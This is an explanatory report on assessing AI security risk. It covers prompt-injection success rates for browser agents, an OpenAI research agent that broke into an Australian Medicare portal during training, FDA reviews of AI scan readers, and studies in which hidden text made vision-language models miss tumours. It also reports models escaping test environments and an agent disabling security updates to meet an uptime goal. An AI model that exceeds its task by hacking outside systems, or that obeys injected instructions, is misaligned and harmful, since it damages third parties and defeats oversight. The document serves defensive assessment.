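A vendor's rate is a probability per attack or per scenario, but a risk assessment needs a probability per year. Before converting between them, the buyer should check that the rate was measured with the same model version, safeguards and kind of work as the product on offer. Versions change quickly. Anthropic published its results for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and by 11 November Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing its successor's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

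The buyer then needs two numbers that the vendor can't supply: how many hostile pages or messages the agent will read in a year, and how much more often attacks will succeed once attackers adapt. In CAISI's test, new attacks succeeded about seven times as often as old ones. Nobody knows whether that ratio holds for current models, so a sensible buyer does the calculation twice, once with the vendor's attack success rate and once with ten times that rate, to see whether the decision changes.

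Suppose someone is considering an agent with an advertised rate of 0.08% for two jobs. The first is summarising the news. The agent reads 100 pages a day, or 36,500 a year, and perhaps one in 10,000 contains instructions that might affect it. That makes about four hostile pages a year, none aimed at this user. The second is paying bills while logged in to the user's bank. The agent reads far fewer pages, but it also reads invoices and payment references, which strangers can write. A thief who knows this can target the user and keep trying, say 100 times.

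| | News agent | Bank agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile items read in a year | 4 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one success at 0.08% | 0.3% | 8% |
| Chance of at least one success at 0.8% | 3% | 55% |
| Loss from a success | €50 | €3,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | €0.16 to €1.60 | €230 to €1,660 |

The numbers of hostile items and the losses are guesses, and the calculation assumes independent attempts and at most one loss a year. Still, the bank agent's expected loss is at least a thousand times the news agent's in both versions of the calculation, even though both agents use the same model with the same advertised rate. The tenfold uncertainty makes no practical difference for the news agent, but it matters for the bank agent because a user might accept an expected loss of €230 a year for the convenience but not €1,660. That user needs either a better test or a control that works even when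 the agent follows the attacker's instructions.

The second option is cheaper. If the bank allows payments only to recipients the user has already approved, a hijacked agent can't send money to a thief. If the agent reads invoices only from known suppliers, the thief may get 5 attempts instead of 100, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to between 0.4% and 4%. Asking the user to confirm each payment also helps, if the user reads what they are confirming. In 2025 Anthropic advised people not to use its extension on financial sites at all. That was good advice when attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time, and it still holds at 0.08% for anyone a thief has reason to target.

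The news agent's low rating depends on what else it can reach. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how harm grows as an attacker combines weaknesses. An injection alone can plant false information in the agent's chat history. An agent with all three parts of the lethal trifecta can also leak the user's private data. Trail of Bits adds that many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on security updates, so an injection could lead to an attack on the browser itself.

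An agent that summarises the news in the user's everyday browser while their bank is open in another tab may therefore combine the bank agent's impact with the news agent's exposure to strangers' pages. With four hostile pages a year and €3,000 at stake, the expected loss is between €10 and €95, about 60 times the figure in the table. The user can avoid nearly all of this loss by running the agent in a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to anything. The loss from a misleading summary remains, and €50 may be too low an estimate of it for a reader who buys shares because of the summary.

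## An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal

An agent can cause damage that nobody told it to cause, so even a perfect defence against hidden instructions would not prevent all harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for information broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

### What the agent did

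Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data.

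OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the incident and says it happened during "internal training and evaluation", so no customer was using the agent. According to Information Age, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It breached the portal without an account or password, needing only enough internet access to send requests to live government websites.

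OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The test file did no harm, but it shows that the agent could alter the server as well as read from it. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

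### Why the government heard only in September

| Date in Canberra | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
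| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials know | 92 |

For most of this time, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. The company found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) links that review to an incident in July, when OpenAI models accessed the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities.

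The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A two-line warning in August would have been more useful than a full explanation in September, because the portal was presumably open to other intruders while OpenAI investigated. Services Australia could still confirm the vulnerability on 15 September.

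OpenAI then sent its e-mail to a public tip-off address that staff checked once a day. It offered a briefing, but according to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

### Before the first run with outside access

An assessment that OpenAI completed just before releasing this agent would have come too late to protect Services Australia. ETSI's standard requires developers to test a system before release, but an agent that can reach real systems can do harm during the test. Developers therefore have to assess an agent before the first run, including any training run, in which it can reach anything outside their control.

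The number of runs makes this more urgent. If one run in 100 million led to a break-in, two billion runs would produce about 20 break-ins. Trials couldn't practically rule out such a rate. That would take about 300 million independent runs without a break-in, by the rule used for the browser agents.

In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also said their models had escaped from test environments that summer and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought there could have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

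In their October 2026 practices for developers, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend restricting an agent to a list of approved sites where possible and sending its traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often. A list of approved sites might not have protected the Medicare portal, because an agent researching medical spending has a good reason to visit it. To protect the portal, the gateway would have had to recognise and block the harmful requests.

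OpenAI could have avoided the problem by giving the agent a saved copy of the published statistics. Live access is useful because copies go out of date and an agent that has practised only on copies may do worse on the real internet. But developers can add live access in stages, after seeing how the agent behaves when a saved site blocks its requests.

### What attacker-centred methods leave out

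An analyst applying STRIDE to this agent in May would have drawn the Medicare portal in the data-flow diagram as an external entity that supplies data. STRIDE covers only spoofing and repudiation for external entities, so the analyst would have asked whether someone could impersonate the portal or whether its owner could deny having sent a figure. No step in the procedure covers what the agent could do to the portal. An analyst who started from OpenAI's assets would also have missed that risk, because the portal belongs to someone else.

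OWASP's category of excessive agency comes closer because it doesn't require an attacker, but none of the three methods tested on the e-mail reporting service found that risk. An assessor needs to ask directly what the system could do to others when nobody is attacking it.

One way to answer this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. The analyst first lists unacceptable losses, which can include losses to outsiders, then works out when each action the system can take would lead to one of them. The research agent mainly sent requests to websites. A request is harmless if it fetches a published table, but harmful if it gets the site to reveal private files. STPA does not require an attacker, so the analyst would have to consider the harmful case even if nobody meant harm.

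### Five groups of risk in a procurement agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends STPA and sorts the risks of agents into five groups. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published this guidance in May 2026 with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when someone steals its identity.
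- Design and configuration risks come from decisions about the set-up, such as checking permissions only when the agent starts.
- Behaviour risks include pursuing a goal in a way the developers didn't intend, as well as following malicious instructions.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, through which one fault can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when people can't work out what caused an action or who is responsible for it.

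In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the first agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the first agent and uses that agent's access to change contracts and approve payments.

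The guidance uses this scenario to illustrate privilege risks, but the scenario also involves the other four groups. The last column of the table gives hypothetical examples of what could go wrong at the same organisation without an attacker.

| Risk group | In the guidance's scenario | With no attacker (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The attacker gains the agent's access to money, e-mail and contracts | The agent changes a contract that it only needed to read |
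| Design and configuration | Nobody reviews the permissions after launch | A manager withdraws the agent's authority over a budget, but it continues to use its old permission |
| Behaviour | The agent carries out the attacker's requests | Told to find the lowest price, the agent breaks into a supplier's website to read rival bids |
| Structure | Other agents trust the compromised agent | The agent misreads a quantity, and the payment agent treats it as confirmed |
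| Accountability | The records look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions | Nobody can tell which agent introduced the wrong quantity |

Narrower permissions would help in both versions, but defences against prompt injection would not help with the rival bids, because no page contains a hidden instruction. A low attack success rate in tests like those for browser agents therefore doesn't show that the agent will respect other people's systems. In a similar example from the guidance, an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

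Ordinary mistakes can also be expensive. Suppose the agent should order 100 boxes of gloves at €80 each but orders 1,000, so the bill is €80,000 instead of €8,000. A limit of €10,000 per order would stop this, but it wouldn't help if the agent ordered the right quantity, missed the supplier's confirmation, and reordered every ten minutes. Between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., it could place 84 orders worth €672,000, each within the limit. A daily limit of €25,000 would stop it after the third order.

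### Whether to use agents only for low-risk tasks

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Their reasons are that agents have all the weaknesses of language models, can combine tools in ways nobody foresaw, and may act faster than people can monitor. They also think gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

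Many organisations have evidently decided otherwise. The guidance itself says that critical infrastructure and defence increasingly use agents to support mission-critical work. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted both the "significant opportunities" and the risks of more capable agents.

There are good arguments for using agents for riskier work than the agencies advise. The most valuable work often involves money or private information, so an agent that can touch neither may not be worth its cost. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider eliminating some low-value processes, which would leave even less for a low-risk agent to do. People also pay the wrong invoices and leak files, so a fair comparison between an agent and the current process would include the mistakes people already make.

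But an organisation can't always tell which tasks are low-risk. Someone who judged the Medicare agent only by its task might have approved it, because researching medical spending looks safe. The danger came from the combination of live internet access, an ability to break into websites and a lack of the usual safeguards. An agent that drafts orders for a hospital's cancer drugs has a sensitive task, but if it can only save drafts for a pharmacist to check, it has few ways to harm outsiders. The main danger is then that the pharmacist misses an error.

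An assessor should therefore rate the agent's access and possible actions as well as its task. Other passages in the guidance support this. They tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would rarely take.

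The advice is most convincing as a starting point. The procurement agent could spend its first months drafting orders for a person to send. If the drafts are good, the organisation could let it send orders under €500, and withdraw that permission if it starts making mistakes. This is close to the phased deployment the agencies recommend, and nobody has to decide in advance that procurement as a whole is low-risk.

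### An incident with no attacker, and whom to tell

NIST, NSA and CISA call this kind of event an "SI control incident", using the US government's new term for AI. The term covers incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep the agent under human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so breaking into a government website can qualify even if the developer never wrote a rule against it.

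"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent's action. An action that results from prompt injection or a planted backdoor counts as instructed and falls under ordinary cybersecurity. The practices also define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a system or its information. The Medicare breach was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Services Australia. Other control incidents might involve no hacking, such as an unauthorised payment or the movement of a machine.

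The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the organisation. The NSA's announcement (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The broader definition is more useful for an assessment because an internal incident may be a warning. A near-miss may be a warning too. The practices define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one. The Medicare agent's failed attempt to get data from the statistics agency was at least a near-miss. If a monitor had stopped the run at that point, the agent would not have reached the portal.

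The practices call for developers to voluntarily coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly after an incident. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the practices apply especially to models that developers have not yet deployed and to those with reduced safeguards, a description that fits OpenAI's agent. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The Medicare case gives this objection some support. The practices ask developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but victims can't report a break-in they haven't noticed, and Services Australia began to investigate only after OpenAI's e-mail.

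Australia plans to make reporting of AI breaches compulsory, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government wants a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that a government review made 18 recommendations, including a duty to report misaligned behaviour and possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harm.

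A reporting duty could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its e-mail. It would not have shortened the previous 54 days, because OpenAI did not yet know about the breach. Better monitoring would have helped more, but it is difficult at this scale. According to Johnson, Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their tests because there is so much data. The October practices caution against relying on AI monitors alone.

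### Six additions to the assessment

The Medicare case adds six items to an assessor's list. The table applies them to the research agent and to the hypothetical procurement agent.

| Item | Research agent | Procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable outside systems | Every live website it can send requests to, including those its task doesn't mention | Suppliers' websites, the bank and anyone it can e-mail |
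| Credentials | None for the portal, so taking away passwords would not have prevented the breach | A separate identity with short-lived keys for each system |
| Spending limits | Limits on computing time and on requests to any one site | Limits per order and per day, which the payment system enforces |
| Reversibility | Someone can delete the test file, but nobody can undo the reading of a private one | A person can delete a draft and perhaps cancel an order, but may not recover a payment |
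| A way to stop the agent | A program that cuts off network access when the agent tries to enter a restricted system | One switch that blocks its access to money, e-mail and contracts, and a person on duty at night who may use it |
| Affected third parties | The owners of the websites and the people whose records they hold | Suppliers, rival bidders and their employees |

The stop mechanism should work without the agent's cooperation, and without a person where the harm would be quick or irreversible. The Medicare agent did its damage between about 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time, and a weekly review of its records would have found the break-in only after it was over.

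For third parties, the assessor should record whom to contact and who is authorized to contact them before an investigation is complete. This is easy for the procurement agent, which deals with a known set of suppliers. A developer can't list the owner of every website that a research agent might reach, but it can keep a list of national cyber agencies. According to Bot Mutiny, the Australian Signals Directorate learned of the breach from Services Australia on 15 September, five days after OpenAI wrote to the public inbox. OpenAI could have sent the same e-mail to the directorate.

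## Security review of an AI tool that reads medical scans

OpenAI decided for itself when its research agent was safe enough to run. But a company that makes an AI tool for finding tumours generally needs permission to sell it in the United States from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices. The application includes a security assessment, which focuses mainly on harm to patients.

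Suppose the tool runs on a server inside a hospital. It takes CT scans from the hospital's image archive, flags those that may show a tumour, and receives software updates from its maker over the internet.

### What the maker submits

The FDA's current guidance is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February. Among other changes, it updates the June 2025 version to align with new quality management rules, according to RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance*. Most of the guidance is not binding, but since March 2023 a federal law has set requirements for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Their makers must submit a bill of materials and a plan for dealing with flaws found after the sale, and must have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. The FDA counts even a USB port as an ability to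 connect, so the tumour tool qualifies.

| Document | Contents for the tumour tool |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Threats to the whole system, from suppliers' code to the disposal of old servers, with all assumptions stated |
| Security risk assessment | A score for each risk before and after controls, and the rule for deciding which scores are acceptable |
| Architecture views | Diagrams and text that show the system's connections and how the maker protects them |
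| Component list | A software bill of materials, with each component's known flaws and the date its support ends |
| Test reports | Evidence that each control works, and the results of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in |
| Update plan | Who watches for new flaws, how soon the maker will fix them, and how the fixes reach hospitals |

The documents have to be linked so that a reviewer can trace a threat from the threat model to its control and that control's test. Penetration test reports should describe the testers' expertise and their independence from the developers. If an outside company did the testing, the FDA wants its original report, not the maker's summary.

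The FDA recommends that makers assume an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay data on it. Under that assumption, a maker can't dismiss a threat by pointing to the hospital's firewall.

The FDA expects at least four kinds of architecture view. A global view shows everything the tool connects to, and an update view shows the path of a software fix from the maker's server to the hospital. Security use case views cover each function through which an attack could affect safety, such as reporting a result. The multi-patient harm view shows how the system resists attacks that could hurt many patients at once. The FDA's example of such harm is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart together and there are too few staff to watch every patient.

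For the tumour tool, the update server is the most obvious route to harm on that scale. Suppose 200 hospitals use the tool and each scans 2,000 patients a month. A malicious update that goes to all of them and stays unnoticed for a week affects about 93,000 scans. If the maker sends each update to five hospitals first and waits a week before sending it to the rest, the update affects about 2,300 scans. But waiting also delays fixes for the most dangerous flaws, which the law requires makers to supply as soon as possible.

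### The threats specific to AI

The FDA's security objectives already apply to devices that contain AI. In January 2025, the agency published more detailed advice in a draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists the seven AI risks that the draft names for security assessments, which are hypothetical examples.

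| Risk | Example with the tumour tool |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds scans with false labels to the training data |
| Model inversion or stealing | Someone uses the tool's answers to recover training data or copy the model |
| Model evasion | Slight changes to a scan make the tool miss a tumour |
| Data leakage | Patients' scans become available to outsiders |
| Overfitting | The tool has learned quirks of the training hospitals' scanners and does badly elsewhere |
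| Model bias | The tool misses more tumours in one group of patients |
| Performance drift | The tool gets worse after a hospital changes its scanner |

The last three can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could also cause them, for example by poisoning only the scans of older women. A fall in accuracy may therefore need both a clinical and a security investigation.

Prompt injection isn't on the list. The omission matters little for an ordinary image classifier, which can't follow written instructions, but it is serious for a tool built on a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text.

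The draft is still not final. The FDA had put the final version on its second-priority list, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, as is drafting separate guidance on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices.

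### Why the FDA asks about exploitability

Singapore's worked example rated each threat by impact and likelihood. The FDA assesses exploitability instead of likelihood, because it considers the chance of a security incident impossible to quantify from historical data or modelling. Exploitability means how feasible or easy it is to exploit a flaw, and by what technical means.

Suppose a bug makes the tool skip any scan with a particular error in its file header, and the error occurs by chance in one scan in 50,000. A hospital with 24,000 scans a year would see it about once every two years, and might reasonably decide to accept it. But an attacker who discovers the bug can put the same error into every scan, so the accident rate doesn't indicate how many scans the tool would skip in an attack.

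Exploitability also tends to rise after a device goes on sale, as attackers' tools and knowledge improve. The FDA therefore lets makers either assume the worst case or justify a lower rating that holds for the device's whole life. It wants makers to design out any flaw listed in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using.

An exploitability rating leaves out how many people will attempt the attack. That makes sense for a device that hundreds of hospitals may use for ten years, because its maker can't know who will want to attack it in year eight. But a hospital deciding whether to spend its security budget on the tumour tool or on its e-mail system needs some estimate, even a poor one, of how often criminals attack each.

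An exploitability rating can also be wrong, but a penetration tester can at least check parts of it, such as whether someone on the network can replace a scan.

### From a security flaw to a harmed patient

The FDA recommends two separate risk assessments. The security assessment identifies flaws and rates how exploitable they are. The safety assessment covers injury, damage to property or the environment, and delayed or denied care. The maker has to explain how it transfers risks from the security assessment to the safety assessment.

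Security assessors might find that anyone who controls the network can replace a scan with an altered one without the tool detecting the change. Safety assessors would then examine what happens to a patient whose tumour the tool misses, which depends on the hospital's procedures as well as on the software.

Reviewers also have to check the controls from each assessment against the other. The maker could have the scanner sign every image digitally and the tool reject any image without a valid signature. This would stop an attacker from altering images on the network, but it might delay care for an emergency patient who arrives with unsigned scans from another clinic. A safer design would send those scans straight to a radiologist, with a warning that the tool hasn't checked them.

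A safety assessment can miss some serious harms. The FDA defines patient harm as injury or damage to health, including death. A thief who publishes a thousand patients' cancer diagnoses may cause no harm under this definition, so the maker needs to assess privacy even if the safety assessment finds nothing wrong.

### The same attack in two hospitals

In the first hospital, a radiologist reads only the scans the tool flags. In the second, a radiologist reads every scan before seeing the tool's result. Suppose each hospital scans 20 patients with tumours a month. The tool alone finds 18 of the tumours, a radiologist alone finds 17, and the two together find 19. For simplicity, assume that radiologists confirm every tumour the tool correctly flags.

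An attacker on the network could make changes to the scans that are too slight for a person to notice but cause the tool to miss half of the tumours it would normally find. Alternatively, the attacker could erase the tumour from half of the scans.

| Tumours found in a month | Hospital that relies on the tool | Hospital where a radiologist reads first |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18 | 19 |
| Slight changes that fool the tool | 9 | 18 |
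| Tumours erased from half of the scans | 9 | 9 or 10 |

The slight changes cause nine more missed tumours in the first hospital and only one in the second. The second hospital is also more likely to discover the attack, because its radiologist would find nine tumours a month that the tool missed, up from one. In the first hospital nobody reads the unflagged scans, so the attack could continue until patients return with symptoms.

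But the radiologist offers almost no protection against the second attack, because the tumour has been removed from the scan and both the radiologist and the tool would read it as clear. An assessor therefore has to check whether the human reviewer sees the same altered data before counting human review as a control. A digital signature added by the scanner would protect both hospitals, unless the attacker had compromised the scanner itself.

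If the two hospitals have the same network, the tool is equally exploitable in both, but the harm differs. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI makes a similar distinction. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA's paper covers how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. A missed tumour is equally consequential in both hospitals, but the tool acts more independently in the first.

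Under the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, the main evidence for an imaging tool that assists a doctor usually comes from a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the tool. More autonomous tools need more evidence of how they perform alone. A reader study that uses only ordinary scans wouldn't show the effect of an attack, so the maker could add some altered scans.

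A maker that sells to both hospitals has to prepare for the first, because the FDA wants makers to control risks for the worst expected environment. A statement in the manual that a radiologist must read every scan first may not be enough, because a busy hospital could follow the rule initially and later read only the flagged scans. That is a reasonably foreseeable misuse.

### Hidden instructions in cancer images

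*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber et al., *Nature Communications*, 2025) tested whether text hidden in a medical image could make a model ignore a tumour. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three for each type of image (CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and photographs of skin). The models were general-purpose, not approved medical devices, and had to describe the image and fill in a template.

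The injected instruction was for the model to name the organ but report that it looked healthy. It appeared in the text of the request, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before. The text in the images was easy to see, very faint, or tiny. There were 594 attacks on four models in total.

| Model | Tumours missed without an attack | Tumours missed with an attack | Share of otherwise detected tumours lost |
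|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

The last column divides the rise in missed tumours by the share of tumours that the model found without an attack. This assumes that no attack helped a model find a tumour it would otherwise have missed. Clusmann and colleagues report lower attack success rates, such as 67% for GPT-4o, because they essentially use the rise itself. GPT-4o already missed 22% of the tumours without an attack, so an attack that worked every time would have scored only 78% on their measure.

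Hiding the text made little difference with GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective on the Claude models, probably because they often failed to read it. With Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate was 69% for easily visible text and 14% for faint text. Putting the instruction in the preceding image did the least harm overall.

The researchers tried three defences: telling the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and doing both. None worked for three of the models, but the ethical instruction reduced the attack success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

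These results are strong evidence that the attack works, but weak evidence of how often it would work on other images, because the hundreds of attacks reused the same 18 pictures. The average success rate was 58% for CT and 32% for ultrasound, but each figure comes from only three patients' images. Every picture showed a cancer, so the study couldn't test whether an attack might make a model report one in a healthy patient. The images were chosen because the cancer looked highly suspicious, yet the models missed between 17% and 41% of the tumours even without an attack. A hospital would have had good reason to reject the models before considering their security.

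### What newer models have changed

Some of the same researchers later worked on *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026). The study tested four models on 100 short clips of surgical video, using eight kinds of task, such as detecting bleeding or finding a sponge left inside a patient. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

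| Model | No attack | Injection in the text | Injection throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the attacks much better than its predecessor and sometimes warned about a suspicious overlay, but it still gave the wrong answer about half the time when the injection lasted the whole clip. Newer models were not always more resistant, since o4-mini-high did no better than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro.

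The attacks also caused false alarms, which in surgery could lead to unnecessary interventions. When a false message reported bleeding in clips that showed none, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. Under attack, it raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy at detecting bleeding from 42% to 67%, but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

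Developers have released newer models since. Claude Fable 5.1 resisted nearly all the injections in Anthropic's agent tests, but those tests measured whether an agent took a harmful action, not whether it misread an image. This matters because some of the surgical attacks were false statements, such as an overlay saying that no bleeding had been detected. A model trained to ignore injected commands may still accept a false label on a scan, since genuine scans often carry labels that it should read.

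### From the laboratory to a hospital network

The attack routes in both studies are realistic, although neither team attacked a working hospital. Clusmann and colleagues point out that outside clinics often supply images, sometimes on unprotected discs, and that a malicious browser extension could change what a doctor sends to a hosted model. Zhang and colleagues think an attack is most likely at the connection between the surgical camera and the model.

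Other parts of the experiments are less realistic. The oncology study used single images, whereas a CT scan usually has hundreds of slices, and an attacker might have to alter every slice that shows the tumour. A real tool may also resize images and adjust their contrast, which could erase faint text or make it obvious. An attacker targeting an ordinary classifier would need an evasion attack instead.

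Attackers may also lack a motive to alter scans. A criminal who can alter scans on a hospital's network can probably also lock its computers and demand a ransom, which is an easier way to make money. The FDA cites a 2020 ransomware attack in Germany that forced a hospital to send patients elsewhere. A hospital should therefore probably worry more about losing access to its scans than about someone secretly changing them. Secret changes would suit someone who wants to harm a particular patient or undermine trust in a hospital, and such attackers are presumably rare.

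Under the FDA's approach, the maker has to deal with the attack even if it is rare. The maker can at least find out whether the attack still works when scans pass through real equipment. It could build a copy of the hospital's system, alter scans at each point between the scanner and the tool, and count the missed tumours. If 300 independent attacks on scans that the tool normally reads correctly caused no misses, the true success rate for that kind of attack would probably be below 1%. The maker would have to repeat the test after changing the model or the image processing.

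### The same classifier in a holiday-photo app

If another company used the same image model and software libraries for a phone app, but trained the last part of the model to sort holiday photos into beaches, mountains and meals, the app would need fewer security controls than the scan reader. The FDA similarly says that a simple unconnected thermometer needs few security controls, but one that is part of a safety-critical control system needs many more.

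| Part of the assessment | Tumour tool | Holiday-photo app |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Open to evasion and to any backdoor in the original model | The same |
| Components | A list of libraries with their known flaws | Largely the same list and the same flaws |
| Worst likely impact | Many patients with missed tumours | A leak of users' private photos and locations |
| Attackers | Someone with access to the hospital's network, its suppliers or incoming scans | Anyone who can open an account or send a user a picture |
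| Testing | Independent penetration tests, altered scans and studies with radiologists | Automated scans for flaws, and tests of uploads and of the separation between accounts |
| Who may accept the remaining risk | The maker, but only if the FDA authorises the device; hospitals for risks they agree to manage | A product manager for wrong labels; senior management, within privacy law, for leaks |

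In a photo app, the evasion attack that hid nine tumours would put a picture in the wrong album, and the company could reasonably decide not to defend against it. But it can't ignore a flaw in the library that opens image files. If the flaw lets a specially made picture run an attacker's code, it may be easier to exploit in the app than in the hospital, because strangers can send pictures directly to the app's users.

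The tumour tool's maker has much less freedom to accept a risk. In one of the FDA's examples, alarm software for a nurses' station lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. If the maker can't supply adequate evidence that the software is safe, the FDA would probably refuse to clear it. A maker can pass some risks on to hospitals or patients, but it must first explain them and should check that the hospital or patient can manage them. For example, a patient at home may not be able to install a firewall as a hospital's IT department can.

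The app qualifies for easier treatment only while its purpose stays the same. If the company added a feature that told users whether a mole looked cancerous, a wrong label could delay someone's care, and the company would probably need the FDA's permission to offer the feature.

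## A recruitment tool under European and US rules

On 30 June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry told McDonald's and the software company Paradox.ai that they could read the records of people who had applied for jobs at McDonald's restaurants. The applicants had used McHire, a website where a Paradox.ai chatbot called Olivia collects contact details, asks about shifts and gives a personality test. The researchers had spent only a few hours on it, according to their own account in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

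They first tried prompt injection, which failed because Olivia seemed to choose from a list of preset replies. They then found a login page for Paradox.ai's staff and guessed the user name and password, both "123456". This made them administrators of a test restaurant. When they opened their own test application, they saw that the browser requested it by number, about 64,185,742. They lowered the number, and the server returned another applicant's name and contact details, along with a token for logging in as that person. The server didn't check whether the account was allowed to see the requested record, a flaw called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

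Carroll and Curry wrote that the flaws exposed the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. That figure matches the record numbers, which may not each correspond to a person. Paradox.ai says in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the records were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. It says the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which included names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and that nobody else had used the test account since 2019.

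Five of the seven records held personal data, but a sample that small is weak evidence against the claim that most records held none. If half the records held personal data, a random sample of seven would include at least five such records about 23% of the time. Even if only one record in ten held personal data, there would be 6.4 million of them. An assessor should rate the impact by what an intruder could have read, because the five records viewed show only that the two researchers acted with restraint.

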